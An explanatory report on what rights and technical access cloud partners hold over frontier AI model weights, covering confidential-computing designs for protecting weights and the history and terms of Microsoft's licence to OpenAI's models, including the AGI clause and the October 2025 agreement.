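# Cloud partners' contractual rights to frontier AI models

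## What does a cloud host hold when it runs another company's AI model?

Some of the companies that develop the most capable AI models run them on hardware rented from cloud companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent much of their hardware, chiefly from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These cloud companies often also invest in the developers, resell the models to their own customers and build rival models, and in some cases they hold contractual rights to the models they host. Most of the contracts are secret or heavily redacted, so outsiders know them mainly from announcements, regulatory filings and press reports.

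Engineers have built ways for a developer to run a model on a host's machines without letting the host see inside the model. If a contract already lets the host use the model, whether this is worth the effort depends first on what the host holds.

### Weights, and why a copy is enough

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the developers of the largest models, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, puts the number of weights in the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk drive.

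Producing those numbers costs far more than using them. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone reproducing such a model would also need the data and the training methods. Someone who already has the weights needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the plan of which calculations use which numbers in which order. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Many engineers at a developer have to know the architecture, and RAND thinks an outsider might infer it from the structure of the weights.

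A copy of the model works without the developer's help or knowledge. The developer's account bans and much of its monitoring run on servers around the model, so the copied file doesn't include them. Whoever holds the copy can train it further, to adapt it to a new trade or remove its refusals, and can also publish it, which can't be undone. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The file's size gives some protection, since a developer can more easily notice terabytes leaving its network, but this helps little against a host that already has the file in its own building.

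### The path through an ordinary host

A developer that wants to offer a finished model to the public from a cloud company's data centre can rent bare machines and build the service itself, or it can hand the model to a service that the cloud company runs, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft's Azure AI services. The weights reach the data centre in much the same way in both cases.

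The developer uploads the model's weights to the host's storage, normally encrypted. A server fetches the file, decrypts it and holds the weights in its main memory. It then passes them to the accelerators, specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic. The accelerators keep the weights in their own memory. Software turns the user's words into numbers, and the accelerators multiply these with the weights, layer by layer, to produce an answer.

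On ordinary machines, the host has a chance to read the weights at every stage. In storage, anyone who can use the decryption key can read them, and the host's own key service often holds that key. In main memory, they are readable by the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several customers. They travel unencrypted from the processor to the accelerator, where debugging functions such as memory dumps can expose them. The host's administrators can also use a control panel to duplicate a machine or rewrite its security settings. None of this requires a break-in, because anyone running a data centre needs these powers.

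The developer cannot simply leave the encryption on, because the multiplications need the actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models require.

If a developer trained its model on the same host's machines, readable weights were there before the developer uploaded anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both train on partners' hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider only how to run finished models, and they caution that an insecure backup elsewhere can defeat the whole security arrangement. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that fine-tuning and other adjustments after the main training run need as much protection as the finished model.

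### The same path with confidential computing

Confidential computing means running software in a hardware-protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. The same deployment could use an enclave on the host's server.

Before uploading the weights, the developer encrypts them with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key. The second key stays inside a key management service, a guarded program that decrypts data on request but never releases the key. The host then stores a file that it can copy or delete but cannot read.

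The server starts the enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, shuts out the operating system and the hypervisor, and disables the debugging functions. Inside sits a loader, a program whose only job is to decrypt a model and run it. The loader contains no secrets, so both companies can inspect its source code. What it lacks is the data key, and it obtains that through attestation (a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running) and key release (the handover of the key once the statement checks out). In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design the exchange runs like this:

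1. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys, one private and one public, and opens a secure connection to the key management service.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, which would change if anyone altered the program, and signs a document containing the fingerprint and the enclave's public key.
3. The key management service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one that the developer approved.
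4. If they match, the service encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it over. Only that enclave can open it. If they do not match, it sends nothing.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

The weights still have to reach the accelerators. NVIDIA's H100 chip has its own protected area, so the enclave can encrypt the weights again before sending them, and the chip decrypts them in its private memory. Accelerators that lack this feature receive the weights unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that such a setup is "not airtight". They also do not cover the links between accelerators, which is a sizeable omission because the largest models run on many chips at once.

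A commercial version appeared in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification from the confidential computing company OPAQUE. Its key service begins with a single-use challenge, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. The developer can withdraw access if conditions change. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The more limited public demonstration runs in one ordinary process on synthetic evidence, without a protected chip.

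### What the design promises, and who holds the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the aim is to let a developer deploy a model with a cloud company "without sharing the model with the service provider". They assume an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the host's own staff. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose definition they quote, promises only that reading the enclave should no longer be an economically or logically viable attack.

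An assurance that a model's weights are encrypted means little unless one knows who can use the key, which depends largely on where the key management service runs. The convenient choice is the host's own key service, under the developer's account. But the host runs that service and could bypass its access rules to get at the key, and an intruder who took over the developer's account could do the same by editing one policy. The developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, which removes the host's access but requires the developer to build the service securely and check attestations correctly, neither of which is easy. The key service can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. RAND's two highest security levels, meant for models that hostile states would try to steal, in effect require this last arrangement.

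If the host alone compiles the loader, the developer cannot rule out a hidden function that leaks the weights, even if the source code looks clean. The companies can address this with a build process that always produces identical output from the same source code, so that each can compile the loader and compare results.

The host also owns the building where the hardware sits. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that the protected hardware was not designed to resist tampering, although attacking it is not trivial. Cohere, a developer that sells this type of service, counts a rogue insider at the cloud provider among the threats it guards against. Cohere's *Security Model* lists invasive probing of chips among the remaining risks, along with side channels, which leak information through things like timing. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it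 comes from an authorised key or from one that an attacker has extracted from the hardware. The design therefore seems strong against a curious technician or a hijacked administrator's account, but much weaker against a host that decides, as a company, to open up its own machines.

Real services can also promise less than the full design. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, keeps a separate deployment account for each developer on Bedrock, and according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the developers cannot enter those accounts. This separation protects customers' data from the developer but doesn't limit what Amazon can see. AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock* lists the latest GPT and Claude models as supported on Mantle, Bedrock's newer engine. Mantle goes further by giving Amazon's operators no way to log in to the machines, but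 the guarantee in AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* concerns customers' data. For model weights, AWS states only that the services handling them carry signed attestation, and doesn't say who holds the keys.

### Licence, ownership and possession

Pogorelec observes that once weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has no technical means of enforcing a contract, and that key release is meant to provide such a means. The contract can put a host in quite different positions, which are easy to confuse.

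The owner of a model decides who may use it and on what terms. Ownership of the weights rests largely on trade secret law, since lawyers dispute whether copyright covers numbers produced by training. American law protects a trade secret only while its holder takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a developer has reason to guard its weights even from a partner it trusts.

A licence is the owner's permission to use intellectual property within stated limits. The limits specify which models and products the licence covers, when it ends, and whether the licensee may pass the permission on. A licence is exclusive if no one else may receive it and non-exclusive otherwise. Under California's SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A licence has to specify which of these it permits, because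 a partner may well have the right to use a model without the right to modify, copy or combine it. Having a licence also doesn't necessarily mean having the model's files. One company may have a licence to sell a model's answers but reach the model only through the developer's servers, while another has a licence that obliges the developer to deliver the weights.

A host possesses a model's weights when they are on its machines, but it possesses very little if the file is encrypted and it has no key. A host that is only paid to run the model has a service contract, under which it supplies the machines for a fee and gains no right to use the weights for anything else.

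A cloud partner may have a hosted copy of a model, which sits on its machines to serve customers, or a licensed copy, which it may hold and use under its own contractual rights. The same file on the same disk can be either, so one would have to read the contract to tell which it is.

The two questions to ask about any host are whether it can read the model's weights and whether it is allowed to use them. "Use" here means running the model for the host's own business, even if the host only sells access to it.

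| | May use the model in its own business | May only run it for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Can read the weights** | Amazon offers DeepSeek V3.2, a model with public weights, on Bedrock | A developer rents ordinary servers for its private model; the host could copy the memory, but the contract forbids it |
| **Cannot read the weights, by design** | The cloud company Cirrascale sells access to Google's Gemini on protected machines | A developer rents protected machines and keeps the key service on its own premises |

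The DeepSeek model was one of six with public weights that Amazon added in February 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). As RAND notes, nobody gains by securing one copy of a model that anyone can download. In the Gemini example, Cirrascale sells the model on its own platform through Google Distributed Cloud, Google's system for running its software in other people's data centres. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, confidential virtual machines and remote attestation protect the weights in use. Cirrascale can thus earn money from a model that it is not supposed to be able to see. The "may use" column covers a wide range of permissions, though, from selling a model's answers to altering the model or using it to help build a new one.

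Confidential computing prevents a host from reading a model's weights. A contract can give the host the right to use the model, and a generous one can also entitle it to a readable copy of the weights. Microsoft has contractual rights to OpenAI's weights. If a partner is already allowed to use a model, what does the developer still gain by preventing the partner from reading the weights?

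## What rights to OpenAI's models did Microsoft hold before October 2025?

Microsoft was at first an ordinary hosting partner for OpenAI, with no rights to its models. By early 2023 it held exclusive commercial rights to OpenAI's technology and had received a copy of at least one model. Those rights excluded any system that OpenAI judged to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the work people are paid for.

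The contracts were secret, and many details came out only through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning their charitable mission, and also sued Microsoft. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, cautions that the exhibits are a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The trial therefore didn't settle who was right about the partnership.

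### From host to licensee

In 2016 OpenAI was a nonprofit that ran its research on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft won it over that year with what Altman called a donation of $50 million in computing over three years. Microsoft hoped for publicity and a well-known customer on Azure, its cloud platform. In 2017 OpenAI wanted thousands of servers to train a system for the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives found the price far too high, and OpenAI went to Google. Microsoft had only a service contract with OpenAI, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

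When Microsoft made its 2019 deal with OpenAI, OpenAI had just set up a company under its nonprofit that could take investors' money but capped their profits, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option for a second billion. GeekWire reports that in return Microsoft received the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. In its answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) describes the investment as part of a deal to supply the computing power it needed, and does not mention the licence.

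Microsoft's internal emails suggest that the licence mattered a good deal. Scott told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates that he had become very worried about how far ahead Google was in training models. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own models, according to Nadella's deposition. Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives, and a licence let Microsoft use that work without repeating it. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make much more from Azure's revenue than from any capped return on the investment.

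Microsoft's licence was limited from the start. OpenAI's July 2019 announcement, quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), referred to licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and called Microsoft the preferred partner for commercialising them. This wording allowed OpenAI to withhold some technologies and excluded any AGI it might build. The 36-page contract, which became a public exhibit at the trial, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short item in The Verge. This is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

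Microsoft could also block major corporate decisions at OpenAI on its own. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists "Major Decisions", including changes of structure, mergers and dissolution, that needed approval from investors who had supplied a majority of the invested money. Microsoft had supplied 85% of it. This veto was unrelated to using the models, but it later became Microsoft's main source of bargaining power.

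### The copy of GPT-3

In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. After Musk publicly complained that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, Altman replied in a private message, "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products", and said that OpenAI remained free to release its work itself (The Verge, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026).

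The message doesn't mention weights, but a copy of a model that another company can run in its own products must include them. MSPoweruser's *Elon Musk accused Microsoft of capturing OpenAI* reports that Microsoft also received the source code and the ability to modify it. So Microsoft had a licensed copy of GPT-3, and confidential computing could no longer have hidden anything about that model from it.

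Microsoft's rights to GPT-3 were exclusive only in that no one else could obtain the model itself. OpenAI went on selling access through its API, a service that lets customers send requests to the model without receiving it. OpenAI could also supervise API customers more closely than it could supervise Microsoft. It monitored the API and cut off customers who used it for things like political spam. As for Microsoft, MSPoweruser said only that the company could presumably be trusted not to misuse the model in such ways.

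Evidence that Microsoft received later models on the same terms is less direct. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, writes that under the October 2025 agreement Microsoft would "retain" rights to the weights and core architecture of OpenAI's production models, which suggests that it already had those rights. It is unclear whether OpenAI also delivered the files, since no statement as explicit as Altman's message about GPT-3 has appeared for GPT-4 or its successors.

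### The rounds of 2021 and 2023

The second investment, of up to $2 billion, closed in March 2021 and stayed secret until January 2023. During the talks, Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI was happy to move significantly from the proposed terms and wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money" as fast as possible. Whether or how the licence changed is unknown, because GeekWire's account of the round covers the money and the negotiations but not the licence.

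Microsoft and OpenAI announced a third round of investment, of $10 billion, in January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT. It brought Microsoft's total to about $13 billion. Microsoft's planning documents, which came out in court, set a target return of $92 billion on its early investment in OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*, 2026). Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that the target was to grow by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it.

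While questioning Nadella, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo described the 2023 licence terms. He said they gave Microsoft wider access to OpenAI's technology, exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's intellectual property, and the right to place 20 Microsoft engineers inside OpenAI during the first three years. Nadella confirmed the point about the engineers and acknowledged that one in ten engineers at OpenAI would then be a Microsoft employee. The placements matter because engineers who work alongside a developer's staff can learn things that the weights don't contain. The evidence for the other terms is a hostile lawyer's summary, which is weaker than the text of the contract would be.

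Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft's licence gave it access to OpenAI's technology through 2030. Nadella told jurors at the trial that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to the technology but no operational control of OpenAI, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026).

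### November 2023: what the rights were worth without OpenAI

On Friday, 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Microsoft had no seat on the board and hadn't been consulted. By then, hundreds of thousands of businesses were building on OpenAI's models or using Microsoft products that contained them, and it was unclear whether OpenAI would survive the week.

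Speaking to a magazine about the possibility that OpenAI might vanish overnight, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." He added that Microsoft was below, above and around OpenAI. Musk's lawyers later treated this as a boast of control. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that he had wanted customers to know they could count on Microsoft and that products such as its assistant Copilot would keep working.

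This is plausible as a statement about existing products, because Microsoft had the computers, a broad licence and, at least for GPT-3, the model itself. But "all the IP rights" was an exaggeration, since the licence ended in 2030 and excluded AGI.

Microsoft's actions that weekend suggest that it didn't think the rights were enough. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that hiring OpenAI's staff would have cost roughly $25 billion, almost twice what Microsoft had invested in the company. He most feared that they would join a competitor, so part of that money would have been for keeping them away from rivals. But Microsoft would also have needed people who could build the next model, because a licensed copy doesn't improve after it is delivered.

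OpenAI reinstated Altman late on the following Tuesday, so Microsoft never had to rely on its rights to run or develop the models alone.

### Influence, and the UK decision

Microsoft influenced how the crisis ended. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave far more credible, which strengthened Altman's position. Altman also texted Nadella and Scott to ask about possible new directors. Nadella replied "No" to one suggestion, and Scott replied "Strong strong no" to another. Nadella testified that he had mostly proposed general business leaders. Bret Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's nonprofit, pointed out that the outgoing board formally appointed the new directors.

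The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a takeover. British merger law recognises several levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to sway a company's policy without being able to dictate it, and moving from there to a higher level can count as a new merger. In March 2025 the authority concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained actual control of its commercial policy, so there was no merger to investigate. The authority stressed that the finding concerned its jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

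The messages about board candidates, which became public later through Musk's lawsuit, broadly fit the authority's description. Nadella and Scott could rule out candidates while OpenAI was desperate for support, but they did so by persuasion, and Altman added Larry Summers to the board after Microsoft's president had called the idea too risky.

### How much OpenAI had to hand over

Two later disputes concerned the reach of the licence, and the accounts of both rest mainly on unnamed sources.

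The first disagreement arose in late 2024 over o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. The Information reported in March 2025 that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had complained on a video call that OpenAI was not giving Microsoft documentation of how it had made o1 reason. If the report is right, Microsoft could sell a model whose most valuable feature it could not reproduce. Microsoft could not have learned from the weights alone what rewards OpenAI had used in training or which attempts had failed. A developer that has to deliver a model can still protect a good part of its lead by keeping its method secret, and the two companies apparently disagreed about whether the contract allowed OpenAI to do so.

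The second dispute was over technology that OpenAI didn't yet own. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf, a startup that makes AI tools for programmers, for about $3 billion. Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot, a direct competitor. In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft's agreement gave it access to all of OpenAI's intellectual property, and that OpenAI did not want Windsurf's to be included. The purchase fell through in July, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology instead. The companies have not published their own account of why the deal failed, and there may have been other reasons. But a licence that automatically covers whatever the developer buys makes the developer a less attractive buyer, because a startup that sells to it also gives the licensee access to its technology.

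### The AGI clause

OpenAI could take rights away from Microsoft mainly through the AGI clause. OpenAI said publicly that its nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that an AGI system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

Accounts differ on what Microsoft stood to lose. Under OpenAI's wording, Microsoft would have lost only the AGI system and kept the earlier models, which is consistent with the "pre-AGI technologies" of 2019. Willison says more broadly that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. Futurism, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, says that the partnership would have ended and Microsoft would have lost access to future products. The narrower reading is better supported because it comes from one of the parties. Even that loss would have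 hurt Microsoft, because it had built Copilot and much of its AI business on OpenAI's models. It would have had to keep selling old models while OpenAI sold something far better.

The definition was also hard to apply, because measuring whether a system outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work" requires first deciding which work counts and how to compare the results. According to Willison, The Information reported in December 2024 that the 2023 agreement had replaced this definition with a financial test. Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The report relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, which are stronger evidence than an anonymous remark, but the agreement itself was not public.

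This kind of test makes sense as protection for an investor, though it sounds odd as a definition of intelligence. Microsoft would lose its claim on new technology only once OpenAI had systems capable of earning enough to pay Microsoft what it was owed. Microsoft's $92 billion entitlement probably made up most of the $100 billion. If the threshold followed that entitlement, it would also have risen over time. At 20% a year, $92 billion grows to about $191 billion after four years. It is unknown whether the contract linked the two.

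At the trial, Molo told the court that the access Microsoft gained in 2023 included AGI, contradicting OpenAI's public statements. He was arguing that OpenAI had given Microsoft too much, so he had reason to read the contract broadly, and OpenAI had reason to stress what it had kept. Both could be partly right. Under a profit test, a system might outperform people at most work and still fall short of the threshold, and Microsoft would then have had a right to something most people would call AGI.

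### Who had leverage over whom

The clause was useful to OpenAI even if it never declared AGI. Nolan writes that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration based on one impressive model. TechCrunch's *The surprising way OpenAI could get out of its pact with Microsoft* cites an October 2024 New York Times report that the clause was originally meant to keep a company like Microsoft from misusing AGI. By then, OpenAI's executives saw the clause as a way to get a better contract, according to a person familiar with the negotiations.

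The two chief executives also disagreed about how close AGI was. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Futurism, Nadella doubted anyone would achieve it, while Altman believed OpenAI was on the verge of being able to declare it. Nadella's doubts would not have protected Microsoft from the AGI clause if the decision lay with a board that disagreed, and a long lawsuit over the meaning of AGI would have unsettled Microsoft's customers whatever the outcome.

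The strength of the threat depends on which definition applied. The 2019 wording gave OpenAI's board wide discretion, while the profit test would have required it to argue that its systems could earn around $100 billion, which is much harder to assert without evidence. The reports of Microsoft's anxiety fit the 2019 wording better, or at least suggest that Microsoft didn't regard the profit test as a complete defence.

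Microsoft could not direct OpenAI, but it could block the company's restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would give up its capped-profit structure, and Nolan reports that some of its investors had made their full funding conditional on the change. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's corporate deals, testified that Microsoft's approval rights from 2019 covered this restructuring. He also said that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI.

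Each side could therefore withhold something the other badly needed, and the negotiations took most of a year. On 11 September 2025 the companies signed a memorandum of understanding that gave them 45 days to agree on final terms. The October agreement let OpenAI restructure and extended Microsoft's access, including access to AGI, to 2032. It also ended the OpenAI board's final say on AGI by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration that it had been achieved.

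## What did the October 2025 agreement give Microsoft, term by term?

On 28 October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new agreement in a joint text, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, which each company published (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025). The contract itself remains secret. The announcement is only a page of bullet points, but it is better evidence than most of what outsiders know about the partnership, because both companies endorsed it and Microsoft filed it the next day with the US securities regulator, where a misleading statement can bring legal trouble.

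Before the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) ran through 2030. In January 2025, Microsoft described them as rights to models and infrastructure "for use within our products like Copilot". The October agreement divided the IP into parts with different end dates. The table lists the October 2025 terms; Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement in April 2026.

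| Subject | Microsoft's right | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | IP rights, including to post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails" | End of 2032 |
| Exclusivity of the IP rights | Microsoft's rights are exclusive | At AGI |
| Architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code | IP rights; these items are not research IP | No separate date; presumably the end of 2032 |
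| Data-centre hardware and software | IP rights; also not research IP | No date published |
| Research IP | Rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods | When a panel verifies AGI, or at the end of 2030 if that comes first |
| Consumer hardware | None | – |
| OpenAI's API | Only Azure may offer it, except to US national security customers | At AGI |
| OpenAI's revenue | A share, reportedly 20% | When a panel verifies AGI |
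| Microsoft's own AGI work | Free to pursue it alone or with others, with compute thresholds if it uses OpenAI's IP | The thresholds apply until someone declares AGI |
| Computing for OpenAI | $250 billion of additional Azure sales, but no right of first refusal | No date published |

### Exclusive until AGI, licensed through 2032

Microsoft gained two more years of rights to OpenAI's models and products, and the companies said publicly for the first time that these rights included post-AGI models. Microsoft's exclusivity could end much sooner than its rights, because it lasts only until AGI arrives. If that happened in 2029, Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models for three more years, but OpenAI could also license them to Amazon or Google.

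Under Microsoft's exclusivity, other cloud companies could still have OpenAI's weights on their machines. Nadella said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that OpenAI could run ChatGPT on any cloud but had to run its API on Azure. Any cloud company that runs ChatGPT hosts a copy of the model, but Microsoft's exclusivity kept such a company from getting a licence to use the model in its own business.

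The line between API and non-API products was less clear for joint projects. Under the announcement, OpenAI could develop products with third parties and serve them from any cloud unless they were "API products", which had to run on Azure. When an interviewer asked about a hypothetical model trained jointly by Salesforce and OpenAI and deployed on Amazon, Nadella replied that such custom agreements would have to run on Azure, with a few exceptions such as the US government. His answer fits the announcement only if "API product" has a very broad meaning, and the companies did not publish a definition.

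The agreement also lets OpenAI release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, if they meet "requisite capability criteria". Publishing a model's weights ends any exclusivity over that model, which is presumably why the agreement covers such releases. The companies did not disclose the criteria, which probably set an upper limit on capability, since Microsoft would have the most to lose from the release of OpenAI's best models.

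### The sentence about the weights

The companies defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". These might include a procedure for selecting training data or the way OpenAI taught its o1 model to reason. Microsoft had reportedly struggled to get OpenAI to document the o1 method. Microsoft's rights to research IP would end in 2030, the same year as under the old agreement, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

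Microsoft's rights to the weights depend on one sentence further down in the same bullet point. Research IP "does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code, finetuning code" or IP related to data-centre hardware and software, and "Microsoft retains these non-Research IP rights". Inference code runs a finished model, and fine-tuning code trains it further. With these, the weights and the architecture, a company could run and adapt a model without OpenAI's help, but it would still not know how to make the next one.

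Microsoft's longer-lasting rights therefore covered the model weights, which confidential computing hides from a host. Its rights to the research methods would expire sooner, and the weights file mostly does not contain those methods.

The sentence is easy to misread because "does not include" appears in a list of what Microsoft was getting. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that Microsoft would receive certain confidential methods, but that these did not include architectures, weights or fine-tuning code. That is accurate about research IP, but without the second half of the sentence, a reader would conclude that Microsoft had no right to the weights at all. It would be just as wrong to conclude that Microsoft would lose its rights to them in 2030 or at AGI, because the companies excluded weights from the category to which that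 deadline applies. The technology site The Decoder correctly read the sentence as an exception under which Microsoft kept its rights. Lockwood, who summarised the announcement on a personal website, found the wording unclear and asked whether Microsoft had rights to both kinds of IP on different terms, which it did.

The 2032 date for the weights is a safe inference. The companies attached that date to "models and products" and gave no date for the non-research IP. But a model is useless without its weights, so a right to the model through 2032 should include them. Nolan reads the terms this way for OpenAI's production models, and Nadella spoke of having access to the models for "seven more years". The inference is weaker for data-centre technology, which is neither a model nor obviously a product.

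SiliconANGLE also reported that Microsoft would not get access to the AI chips OpenAI was developing with the chip company Broadcom. But the announcement excludes only consumer hardware, and Microsoft kept its rights to IP related to data-centre hardware. When an interviewer on the podcast asked how much access Microsoft had to OpenAI's chip programme, Nadella answered, "All of it," and confirmed that consumer hardware was the only exception. If OpenAI used its own chips to keep model weights secret from the companies hosting them, Microsoft would be entitled to know how those chips worked.

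### A model that OpenAI never releases

The companies gave one example of research IP, "models intended for internal deployment or research only". This is puzzling because a model consists largely of its weights, which their next sentence excludes from research IP.

Suppose OpenAI finished a model in 2027 and used it only to help its own researchers, and the panel verified AGI in 2029. Microsoft's right to the model's weights would depend on how one reads the two sentences together.

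The sentence that excludes weights begins with "Beyond that", which can mean "apart from the internal models just mentioned". On that reading, all of an internal model, including its weights, would be research IP, and only the weights of other models would be excluded. Microsoft could then use the internal model until the panel's decision in 2029.

Alternatively, the exclusion might apply to all weights, whatever the model is for. Microsoft would then keep its right to the internal model's weights through 2032. But a model without its weights, architecture and code has very little left to count as research IP, so the companies' example would cover almost nothing.

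Nolan offers another reading, in which Microsoft would have rights to the weights and core architecture of production models only, and no access to those of models considered "research". Microsoft would thus learn some of OpenAI's methods but never receive the internal model. This arrangement is hard to find in the text, though it would be a sensible bargain. Microsoft had rights to research IP, and the companies themselves give internal models as an example of it. Nolan gives no source for the reading.

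| How one reads the terms | Right to the internal model's weights in 2028 | After the panel verifies AGI in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| An internal model is research IP, weights included | Yes | No |
| Weights are never research IP | Yes | Yes, through 2032 |
| Microsoft has rights only to production models' weights | No | No |

Treating the whole internal model as research IP fits the wording best, because it gives both sentences a purpose. It would also have let OpenAI keep its most capable systems from Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to research IP would end once the panel had verified AGI, so Microsoft would have no right to any later model that OpenAI kept for internal use, even though the licence covered post-AGI models. OpenAI would have to give up selling such a model, but it could still use it to train a smaller one for sale, and Microsoft would be entitled only to the smaller one.

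The word "intended" adds to the uncertainty because the companies did not say who decides what a model is intended for. If OpenAI built a model for research in March and put it into ChatGPT in September, the model would presumably move to the 2032 deadline. The companies also did not say what happens if OpenAI keeps postponing a release.

Microsoft's published version also omits the comma in OpenAI's "Beyond that, research IP does not include". The omission is almost certainly a slip, because if "that research IP" is read as one phrase referring back to the internal models, the sentence has no subject. The contract probably defines these terms properly, but the public text alone doesn't show what rights Microsoft had to an unreleased model's weights.

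### Who could decide that AGI had arrived

OpenAI still had to make the first move by declaring AGI, but an "independent expert panel" now had to verify the declaration.

OpenAI had good reasons to want the panel to verify AGI. *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* (Ford and Ghaffary, 2025) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue. Those payments would stop once the panel verified AGI, though the new agreement let OpenAI spread them over a longer period. Microsoft would also lose its exclusivity and its access to research IP. It would keep its licence to the models, so a premature declaration had become much less dangerous to products like Copilot.

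The companies did not say who would appoint the panel's members, what definition of AGI they would apply, what evidence OpenAI would have to show them or how long they could take. They also did not mention any way for Microsoft or the panel to start the process. If OpenAI built AGI without announcing it, Microsoft would apparently keep receiving its share of revenue, so OpenAI had a reason to announce it.

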